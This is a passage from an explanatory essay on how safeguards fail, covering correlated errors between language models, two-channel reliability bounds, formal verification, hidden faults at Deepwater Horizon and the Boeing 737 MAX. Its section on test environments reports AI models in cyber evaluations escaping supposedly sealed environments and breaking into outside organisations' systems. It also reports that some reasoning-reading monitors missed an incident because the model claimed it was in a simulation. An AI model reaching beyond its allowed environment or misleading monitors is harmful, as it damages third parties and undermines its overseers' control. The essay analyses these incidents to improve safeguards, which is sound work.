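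*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model, at 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

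This was one test in one field, and the weaker models no doubt made the vote less accurate. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers in other datasets. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their mistakes, so using better models may not solve the problem.

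A developer who uses one model to check another therefore needs to know how often the checker misses the other model's mistakes. That rate could be much higher than the checker's error rate on ordinary questions.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which probabilities can legitimately be multiplied. The idea came from Sizewell B, where the main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and nobody expected to show that it was free of faults. The backup did much less and needed no software, so it was simple enough that its designers might have got it completely right.

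They call a channel, meaning one of the two safeguards, *perfect* if it has no design faults and so will never fail because of one, however many demands it meets. Suppose channel A is complicated and channel B is very simple, and either can shut the plant down. If B is perfect, they can't both fail. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

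This works because whether B is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. If A fails on a demand, that demand was probably a hard one, so an ordinary backup would be more likely to fail on it too. The bound already allows for this by assuming that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The only remaining question is whether B has any faults, and once the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about that.

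In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and some doubts affect both channels. The designers of both may have misunderstood what the plant needs, for example. Littlewood and Rushby cover these doubts with a separate allowance *C*, and assume that both channels are certain to fail if such a shared fault exists. The bound becomes roughly

C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

In their example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, and C is one in 100,000. The result is

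10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵,

or one failure in 50,000 demands. If A's failure probability and B's chance of imperfection both fell to one in 10,000, their product would shrink to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C.

Each of the three numbers needs its own evidence. The figure for A can come from realistic random testing, which Littlewood and Rushby think is feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands.

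Testing alone cannot establish the claim about B, because the claim is that B has no faults, not just that it seldom fails. An assessor would also want a very simple design, a precise statement of what it must do, and a proof that it does so, along with tests that find no failures. If anyone then finds a fault, the claim is false, and Littlewood and Rushby say the engineers must replace the whole channel. They suggest that a chance of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 is believable, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such figures. Zhao (2016) says in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* that perfection can never be certain, so one can claim only a probability of it. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the method to channels that are only "quasi-perfect".

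Assessors can also account for their uncertainty about each figure by multiplying the figures and adding their doubts. If they are 95% confident in the figure for A and 90% confident in the figure for B, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be 85% confident in the product.

The method covers only design faults, so assessors have to add the chance that a part wears out or breaks. The second channel also makes it more likely that the plant shuts down when nothing is wrong, because either channel can trigger a shutdown.

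C is the hardest number to support. Engineers can look for shared sensors, power supplies and rooms, ask people outside the project to check the requirements, and keep the channels physically apart. For British nuclear plants, the lowest recommended claim for common-cause faults is one in 100,000, however good the analysis looks. At Fukushima Daiichi, the diesels were needed whenever the grid failed, so C had to include the chance that whatever brought down the grid would also flood the basements.

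## Mathematical proof and what it leaves open

Tests can't show that Sizewell B's simple backup is free of design faults, because they cover only a sample of the demands it could face. *Formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program or chip design does what a written specification requires, can cover all of them.

### A proof about the valve's controller

The *specification* is a statement, written in formal logic, of what the program must do. Engineers also need a *model* of the program, a mathematical description with fixed rules for what each instruction does. They then prove that every behavior the model allows satisfies the specification. Such proofs can run to millions of steps, so people build them with a *proof assistant*, software that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

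Suppose the valve's controller reads the pressure ten times a second and runs this program:

if the reading is above 100 bar, send "close"; otherwise, send "open".

The specification requires the program to send "close" whenever the reading is above 100 bar and "open" whenever it is 100 bar or less. Without the second requirement, a useless program that always sent "close" would pass.

The proof has two cases, because every reading is either above 100 or not. If it is, the program sends "close", as the first part of the specification requires. If it isn't, the program sends "open", as the second part requires. The program therefore meets its specification for every reading.

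Engineers could also test a program this small on every possible reading. But if the controller used its last ten readings, each a 16-bit number, there would be 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. A computer testing a billion of them a second would need more than 10³¹ years, but a proof can cover them all at once.

The theorem about the controller is true, but the vessel can still burst.

The specification may be wrong. Suppose a partly blocked outlet pushes the pressure to 101 bar. The valve shuts, the pressure falls to 99, and the controller opens the valve again, as the second part requires. This repeats until the valve jams open. The engineers wanted the valve to stay shut until someone had inspected the plant, but the specification didn't include that requirement.

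The hardware model may be wrong. The proof treats a reading as a number with no upper limit. The real sensor sends the pressure in tenths of a bar as a ten-bit number, which returns to zero after 1,023. If a surge takes the pressure from 95 to 103 bar between two readings, the sensor sends 1,030 − 1,024 = 6. The program reads this as 0.6 bar and sends "open".

The environment may also differ from what the engineers assumed. The theorem is about the sensor's reading, and ice in the tube leading to the sensor could hold that reading at 60 bar while the pressure in the vessel reaches 120 bar.

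What the engineers proved has the form

if the hardware behaves as modelled, then the program meets its specification.

To conclude that the vessel won't burst, they also need to know that the hardware behaves as modelled and that meeting the specification is enough to protect this vessel in this plant. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call establishing the second point *validation*. They say that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate. In their view, stating the assumptions about the environment is often among the hardest and most error-prone parts of engineering a system.

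A proof therefore mostly removes mistakes in the working, and does not reduce doubts about the theory and the model. If a machine-checked proof made the assessor of the valve report certain of the report's arithmetic, her overall confidence would rise only from about 95% to about 96.5%.

### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s, three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a fault could kill people. They kept it very simple so that they could prove its design correct. A newspaper article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991) quotes the laboratory's director calling VIPER "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design". Some advertisements made the stronger claim that the chip itself had been proved to conform to its specification.

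The chip was too complicated for a direct proof with the methods of the time. MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* that the team instead planned a chain of proofs linking four descriptions of the chip. The top-level specification described how each instruction affected the chip's memory and registers. The "major-state machine" broke each instruction into steps, the "block model" showed the main components, and the last description showed the individual logic gates.

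Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed the VIPER verification work for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* and found that much of the chain of proof was missing.

| Link | What the researchers had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | a machine-checked proof of over a million steps | nothing, but no finished proof connected it to the levels below |
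| Top level to block model | machine-checked analysis of over seven million steps | the final comparison between the two, including the arithmetic |
| Block model to logic gates | simulation with over 6,000 patterns of inputs | a proof that the patterns covered every case, and a formal check of the complete arithmetic unit |

The first link also shows why machine checking matters. John Cullyer, who led the VIPER team, had proved it by hand in three weeks. Avra Cohn at the University of Cambridge then spent six months turning his proof into one that a computer could check, and found that the major-state description was wrong, so his proof had reached a false conclusion. For example, the description tested whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one the chip had just fetched. The chips did not have these errors, because nobody had used that description to build them, but for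 the same reason a proof about the description revealed little about the chips.

Even a complete chain of proofs would have left gaps, because the top-level specification did not cover resetting the chip from outside or what happens when the memory fails to respond. VIPER's designers had made it stop if the memory failed to respond, for safety, but no proof against this specification could show that it would.

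In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn pointed out that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip or about what its designers had in mind. A proof can only connect one written description with another, and either may be inaccurate. She warned that if people took the advertisements to mean that a design failure was impossible, the results could be catastrophic.

Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had been thoroughly simulated and informally checked, but not formally verified. MacKenzie notes that their firm was developing a verified processor of its own and could be seen as a rival. But Cullyer had read a draft of their report and written "agreed" repeatedly in the margin.

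By then a small firm called Charter Technologies had bought rights to sell VIPER's software and development tools, but few customers wanted a slow and unfamiliar chip. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) reproduces a *Computer Weekly* article about the dispute. Cohn had delivered a critical report to RSRE in May 1988, and Charter said it did not see her findings until mid-1989. When an Australian company building railway signals around VIPER threatened legal action, the ministry replied that the matter was one of interpretation and that "Nothing can be described as absolutely fail safe."

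In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry for misrepresentation, alleging that the design had not been proven and that Charter had wasted its money as a result. The ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 towards the ministry's legal costs in case Charter lost. Charter stopped trading that May and dropped the case, so no judge had to decide what counts as a proof.

That month, a minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about how far VIPER was "proved", but that nobody had found an error in its design and that it was still the best processor available for safety-critical work (Hansard, 1991). He added that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used it. Three years earlier, another minister had expected VIPER to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

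The ministry may well have been right about the chip. MacKenzie also reports that no bug had turned up, despite unprecedented scrutiny. But Charter's complaint was about the evidence, and a device can work perfectly even if its maker's claim to have proved it correct is false. Some people defended the claim by arguing that mathematicians hardly ever write fully formal proofs. This is a fair defence of Cullyer's method of working by hand, but it doesn't excuse the gap at the gate level, because mathematicians who check 6,000 cases also have to show that there are no others.

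### Fetzer's objection

While Cohn was finding gaps in one proof, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof could do what people wanted. He made the argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in a leading computing journal in September 1988.

1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises.
2. An algorithm is an abstract object, so a proof can settle what it does, just as a proof can settle a question about triangles.
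3. A program running on a computer is part of a physical process.
4. What that process does depends on how the machine behaves, which people can learn only from experience and never with certainty.
5. So no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.

Computer scientists were furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, said Fetzer had misrepresented their goal, because they had never sought an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If any program would satisfy the specification, the proof takes a single step, so at least some programs can be verified.

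Ladkin's argument works against the claim that verification is impossible, but a specification that anything satisfies doesn't help the valve's owner. The argument also doesn't address a weaker version of Fetzer's view. Fetzer later insisted he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. On that view, a proof about a controller is like an engineer's calculation for a bridge. The calculation may be flawless, but whether the bridge holds still depends on the strength of the steel.

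The two sides seem to have agreed more than their tone suggests. The letter was right that careful researchers did not promise certainty, as Cohn's work shows, but some of VIPER's advertisers came close to promising it. In his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, John Kershaw, who also led work on VIPER, accepted Fetzer's point. Informal argument, simulation and testing had made him confident that the chips were correct, but he agreed that nobody could strictly claim to have proved a physical device correct.

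Fetzer's conclusion applies to every engineering calculation, so it can't show that proofs are less useful than other methods. Judging how much proofs help requires evidence of how verified systems perform in practice.

### How verified software has turned out

A compiler translates programs into instructions for a particular processor, so a bug in the compiler can make a correct program behave incorrectly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers by generating random programs, translating each with several compilers and comparing the results. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years, and every compiler they tested produced wrong instructions for at least one program.

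One of these compilers was CompCert, whose central stages have a machine-checked proof. Some of the bugs the researchers found in it were in an early stage that the proof didn't cover. Others arose because the model of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, much as the valve's model left out the limit on a reading. After about six years of computer time, they had found no bugs in the verified central stages, though they found bugs in the central stages of every other compiler they tested.

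Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and other software. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. Some of these bugs could crash a server or give users wrong answers. They found none in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with each other, even though such protocols are known to be hard to get right.

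Neither study measures how much safer a verified system is overall, and a search that finds no bugs doesn't show that there are none. But in both studies the proofs seem to have removed the kind of error they addressed, and the bugs that remained were in things people had assumed. Similarly, the retrospective *VIPER project* reports that most of the project's problems arose where one description had to be translated into another.

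The operating-system kernel seL4 is an example of how to be open about this. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. According to the seL4 website, this rules out whole classes of common mistakes, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

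Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the machine and 600 lines of lower-level code were correct. According to the seL4 project, users no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool can now check its output directly, at least when the compiler uses moderate optimisation. The other assumptions are public. For example, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it is running within its operating conditions.

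A buyer can use such a list to decide what to check by other means. For the valve, the buyer would test the real sensor above 102.3 bar, look for ice in the tube and watch what happens when the pressure falls after a shutdown. VIPER's buyers had no such list, and most learned about the gaps from outside critics.

Proofs and tests also support each other. On its own, a failure-free test run gives only an even chance of another equally long one. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if earlier analysis has made an assessor, for example, 95% confident that the system has no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. This helps only if the 95% takes account of the assumptions behind the analysis, because even a perfect proof doesn't justify that confidence if the specification is wrong.

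### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for advanced AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose three components:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it
- a *safety specification*, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable
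- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may limit the probability of an unacceptable effect, for example to less than one in a million. Like the theorem about the valve, it depends on the world model being adequate, so the risk estimate must also include the chance that the model is inadequate.

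Critics think the plan fails because of its world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people can't describe the physical world accurately or completely enough to prove the things that matter most. A model of the valve has to include a pipe, a sensor and perhaps ice, but a model for an AI system that advises millions of people would have to cover human behaviour, because the system affects the world through what those people decide to do. The specification is also difficult, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm.

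The AI system itself is a further obstacle to proof. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers assure critical systems by understanding almost completely how they work, and consider this infeasible for machine learning. Training shapes a neural network's behaviour by setting what may be billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers why the network behaves as it does.

Supporters of guaranteed safety have answers to each of these points. A world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, but the proof then has to hold for all of them. A monitor can watch for events that the model ruled out and hand control to a simpler backup if one occurs. The proof could also cover the actions a system is allowed to take, so nobody has to understand the network that proposes them. And AI systems could do much of the work of writing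 the models and proofs.

These answers are fairly convincing for narrow jobs. If an AI system proposes how to run a power grid, a simple program could check each proposal against the known limits of the power lines before anyone acts on it. The answers are much weaker for a general assistant. A world model broad enough to include everything people might do with the assistant's advice would probably include disasters, and then no proof of safety would be possible. A monitor may also detect a false assumption too late to prevent the harm.

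Bloomfield and Rushby favour a related approach, in which engineers rely for safety on simpler "guards" that monitor the AI components. They admit that this is difficult when the guard itself needs AI to perceive its surroundings. Engineers could prove that a driverless car will always brake in time for a vehicle at a given distance, but the car may still depend on a neural network to detect that vehicle. If the network misses it, the proof doesn't help, just as the valve's proof didn't help when ice blocked the tube.

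In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme on these ideas, led by Dalrymple, but no general-purpose AI model on sale in 2026 comes with such a guarantee. AI systems have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs, which makes the verifier easier to build. They can also help draft world models and specifications, but people still have to check that the models match the world and that the specifications describe what people want.

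## Safeguards that have failed without anyone noticing

A shutdown valve can stand open for years with gas flowing through it, and a valve that has jammed open looks the same from the outside as one that is ready to close. The jam is a *hidden fault*, one that shows only when somebody tests the safeguard or needs it. Neither a proof about the valve's program as written nor a log of past tests shows whether the valve works now.

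Harmless failures are easier to spot than dangerous ones. If a shutdown valve closes when nothing is wrong, production stops and the staff know within minutes. If it jams open, they don't find out until the next test or emergency.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose valves of this type jam on average once in ten years, a rate of λ = 0.1 per year, and technicians test this one every *T* years. The chance that it jams between two tests is about λ*T*. It is as likely to jam early in that period as late, so on average it stays jammed for half the period, *T*/2, before a test reveals the fault. The expected jammed time between tests is therefore λ*T* × *T*/2. Dividing by *T* gives the share of time for which the valve cannot do its job:

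average unavailability ≈ λ*T*/2.

If emergencies arrive at random times, this is also the valve's probability of failure on demand from hidden faults. With yearly tests it is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%, and with monthly tests it is about 0.4%. If the pressure runs away once a year, a plant using this valve would have an unprotected runaway every 20 years on average with yearly tests, and every 240 years with monthly tests.

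The formula overstates the problem when tests are far apart, because a valve that has already jammed can't jam again. The exact chance that an untested valve has jammed by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is 63% after ten years. The table uses this exact formula.

| Time between tests | Average share of time the valve is broken | Chance that it is broken just before a test |
|---|---|---|
| one week | 0.1% | 0.2% |
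| one month | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| one year | 5% | 10% |
| five years | 21% | 39% |
| ten years | 37% | 63% |

A reliability figure for an idle safeguard therefore depends on a test schedule. To keep this valve below one failure in 100 demands, technicians must test it about every ten weeks, and if they stop, the figure no longer applies.

All of this assumes a test finds every fault. Suppose a fifth of the valve's failures show only when it has to close against full flow, and technicians turn the gas off for every test. Those failures stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. In that case, the valve is broken about 13% of the time with yearly tests and about 10% with monthly ones. The extra tests hardly help because most of the remaining risk comes from faults the test can't find.

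### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig that Transocean operated for BP. Eleven people died. A *blowout preventer*, a 400-ton stack of valves and rams for sealing the well, stood on the seabed. Its last resort was the *blind shear ram*, a pair of blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and close the hole. An automatic "deadman" system was supposed to close the ram if an explosion cut the rig's power, communications and hydraulic lines.

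BP and Transocean required two barriers against a blowout during various phases of drilling, and counted an open blowout preventer as one of them because they assumed someone or something could close it. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Blowout Preventer System* (2012) describes "misplaced trust" among regulators and many industry leaders in the preventer as a fail-safe device. A 2009 study had put its reliability on demand at 99%, based on the share of installed hours that preventers were out of action. But a downtime log normally includes only the faults that somebody has noticed, so a preventer on the seabed with an unnoticed flat battery would count as working.

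In 2002, consultants working for the US regulator reviewed tests of whether seven rigs' preventers could cut the pipe and seal. Five did so in the workshop, but after the consultants allowed for the pressure at depth, only three out of six passed.

After the accident, engineers recovered the preventer and took it apart. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) gives the fullest account of what they found in the deadman's two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod. Either pod alone should have been able to close the ram.

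Several wires in the blue pod were missing, broken or in the wrong place. The board believes that the pod therefore wrongly registered a loss of power and communications from the rig, and ran on its emergency battery until the battery was flat. This had happened before the day of the accident.

In the yellow pod, the fault was in a small electrically operated valve that controlled the ram. The valve had two coils, so that one could open it if the other failed. Somebody had wired it wrongly, so when both coils were powered, their magnetic fields opposed each other and the valve stayed shut. But a different battery in the yellow pod was probably dead too, which left one coil unpowered and allowed the other to work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wrote that the two faults "fortuitously cancelled each other out".

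The ram probably moved that night, though other investigators have given different accounts. It failed to seal the well because the pipe had buckled and lay off-centre, partly outside the blades. The hidden faults in the pods may not have changed the outcome, but that was luck, because the board thinks the deadman would have been unlikely to close the ram if the second battery had been good.

Routine tests missed all this. The crew tested the preventer every week, but concentrated on the parts used in daily drilling. The rules required weekly tests of the ram's low-pressure circuit, which closes the ram when no pipe is in the way. The miswired valve was in the separate high-pressure circuit that closes the ram in an emergency. Neither US regulations nor industry guidance required anyone to test the deadman.

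The crew couldn't check the blowout preventer's condition from the rig either. The preventer sent a signal back when it received a command, but had no sensors to confirm that a ram had moved or that the well was sealed. The manufacturer sold equipment for monitoring the pods' batteries from the rig, but the *Deepwater Horizon* didn't have it. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that if a deadman's batteries or electronics failed, the first sign would be that it didn't operate when needed.

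US rules now require crews to test the deadman, but in 2014 the board warned that a preventer with the same faults might still pass. The preventer had two pods with two computers each, and any one of the four computers could complete the sequence. A crew that tests the whole system at once sees the ram close whether all four computers work or only one does. Suppose that two pods each fail silently once in ten years on average, independently of each other, and technicians only ever test them together. If every test succeeds for five years, there is still a 56% chance that one pod has already failed and left the system without a backup.

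In their first round of work, even the investigators concluded that the miswired valve worked, because their test equipment powered both coils when they thought it was powering one, and one when they thought it was powering both. The yellow pod also passed three full trials of the deadman sequence, most likely because a weak battery died during the first.

### Test environments that were connected to the internet

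AI developers test how well their models can break into computers by having them attack simulated networks to find a hidden piece of information. The models are supposed to be unable to reach any real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic on 30 July 2026, disclosed that some of these test environments had been connected to the internet, and that Anthropic's Claude models had used the connection to break into the systems of three outside organisations.

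Anthropic had believed that the environments had no internet access, and had told the models so in their instructions. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the environments, and said that neither company had known about the connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional. It adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, which may help explain why the two companies understood the setup differently. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's assumptions with its customers.

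People had also removed other safeguards because they were relying on the missing barrier to contain the models. Anthropic ran them without the filters and monitoring that protect its released products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do unaided. It acknowledged that this is safe only if the test environment contains the model.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar, and found a fault that nobody had found by inspecting the environments. It reviewed 141,006 runs. It stopped its cyber tests on the first day of the search and had identified three incidents by the second, the earliest from April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

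That search missed a set of records from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic did not notice the gap until August, when it came across the records while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the belief that these environments were sealed had been false for at least six months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

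The connection went unnoticed for so long partly because most runs never used it. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 complete records would have had at least a 90% chance of finding no incidents. The clean records showed only that models seldom went outside. Trying to connect to a harmless outside address from inside the environment could have exposed the fault in seconds.

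Other laboratories had relied on the same contractor. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, though Anthropic reported that its first three incidents arose in three different scenarios. Either way, the three companies had a common-cause failure, and hiring an outside specialist had not given any of them an independent check on the barrier.

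In OpenAI's own case in July, by contrast, a barrier existed, but the models breached it by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commentary in SC Media argues against treating the two kinds of failure as one. The distinction matters for prevention because checking for an internet connection beforehand would have exposed the fault at Irregular, but at OpenAI it would probably have shown the barrier working. Finding an unknown flaw requires people who try to break the barrier. They may not succeed, so a second barrier and someone watching for a breach are also needed.

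The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, but it did not involve a false claim of isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Checking the safeguard that is actually installed

A good check covers the whole function, from the event that should trigger the safeguard to the effect it should have. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes an inadequate one at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion followed the overfilling of a unit in 2005. A high-level alarm should have sounded but didn't, probably because of a defective float. Technicians had tested that alarm every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a metal rod instead of raising the liquid, which was the manufacturer's method. Using the rod showed that the alarm sounded when the float rose,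 but not that the float would rise in liquid.

For systems with backups, the tester also has to check each channel alone. The factory test for the *Deepwater Horizon*'s blowout preventer ran each of the four computers through the sequence separately, first cutting power and communications before hydraulic pressure, then in the reverse order. According to the board, neither the blue pod's wiring nor the miswired valve could have passed this test. For an AI test environment, the equivalent is to try the connection from every machine the model can use, with the same settings as the real run. Reading the contract or the configuration file isn't enough, because the mistake may be in how somebody applied it.

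The check has to be repeated after every change. Transocean's emails suggest that its staff had rebuilt the miswired valve on the rig. The company's instructions required them to power both coils afterwards and confirm that the valve opened, which would have exposed the mistake, but the board found no record that anybody had done so. Changes outside the system count too. Irregular had invented a company name for one scenario without realising that it matched a real web address. Because people register new addresses all the time, Irregular now wants to repeat checks for such matches before each run. The SC Media commentary also recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run's configuration and network access, so that when they find a fault, they can tell which earlier runs it affected.

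An independent inspector can help because the people who installed a safeguard are likely to repeat their own assumptions when they check it. Britain, Norway and Australia require independent verification of safety-critical offshore equipment. The United States did not in 2010, although Transocean had paid for an outside assessment of the rig weeks before the blowout. The assessment recommended protective paint, new valve handles and recertification of some of the preventer's seals, but it covered the rig's general condition and did not check whether its emergency systems would work. The board warns that without a regulator's involvement, verification can decline into one company paying another to say it is safe. But even the prospect of outside scrutiny can help, as when Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing records for METR.

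Automatic monitoring can reveal a fault sooner, provided the monitor doesn't make the same mistake. Anthropic later tried several monitors on the records of its first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. But some monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed one incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true.

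Tests also cost something, and more of them is not always better. If the plant keeps running while technicians have the valve out of action for *d* years per test, the total unavailability is about

λ*T*/2 + *d*/*T*,

which is smallest when *T* = √(2*d*/λ). For tests that take eight hours, the best interval is about seven weeks, and the valve is then unavailable about 1.4% of the time. Testing it every week would raise this to nearly 5%, about as bad as testing once a year. Mistakes during tests matter as well. If a mechanic leaves the valve disconnected after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, that alone adds about 1%, more than twice the 0.4% that jamming contributes with monthly tests.

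Some tests damage the safeguard. Cutting a drill pipe can ruin a shear ram's blades, so the industry doesn't regularly test the cut and relies on factory trials and the manufacturer's figures. Crews can still operate the high-pressure circuit with no pipe in the way, though the board notes that doing this too often would wear the ram. Operators can also cut pipe with a sample of identical rams on land, but that doesn't reproduce a buckled pipe under pressure in a flowing well. *Years After Deepwater Horizon, Drilling Safety Breakdowns Put Offshore Workers at Risk*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, cites a 2015 official study that found companies were still not testing preventers in "Macondo conditions".

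Other tests endanger outsiders. The evaluations at Irregular were safety tests that developers ran to find out what a model could do before they released it. Releasing models without testing them would also be risky, and a test that is too mild may miss what an attacker could do with the model. But developers can first confirm that the environment is sealed, using a simple program that does no harm if it gets out, and only then put in a model with instructions to attack.

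## Safeguards that depend on people and institutions

If a plant's automatic shutdown valve jams, an operator can still close another valve by hand, so a risk analyst may count the operator as a backup. Suppose the automatic valve fails once in 1,000 demands, and the analyst assumes that the operator fails in one emergency in 100. She then calculates that both will fail once in 100,000 demands. Technicians have tested the valve 1,000 times, but probably nobody has tested the operator in anything like a real emergency.

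### The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on a similar assumption about the pilots of its 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. The aircraft's new, larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. Sensors on the fuselage measured the *angle of attack*, roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

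A false reading could make MCAS lower the nose, and the pilots were the safeguard against this. They could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, or use two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, lists Boeing's assumptions about the pilots. Boeing assumed they would easily recognise the problem and correct it at once with their normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

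The assumed speed of response also came from FAA guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, examined this guidance. It told test pilots to allow time to recognise a fault, often one second, and three more seconds to react. Manufacturers seemed to take this to mean that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move little more than one degree, which pilots should easily overcome. But MCAS could move it by 2.5 degrees at a time, over about nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face more than twice the expected movement.

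On these assumptions, Boeing rated an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that this rating did not require backups such as a second sensor. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. An earlier version of MCAS, on a US Air Force tanker, used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft of the 737 MAX pilots' manual.

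Some Boeing engineers saw the danger. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. In one Boeing test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic".

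In October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia read about 20 degrees too high. On the first flight with this fault, MCAS lowered the nose several times before the crew used the cutout switches, on the advice of an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. They landed safely but did not report using the switches. The next day another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

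The FAA then told crews to use the cutout switches if this happened. In March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The crew apparently did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest they later reconnected the motor. MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died.

Pilots had therefore saved the aircraft in one of the three known cases in which they needed to. Three cases are too few to estimate their success rate well, but Boeing had in effect assumed in its assessment that they would succeed every time.

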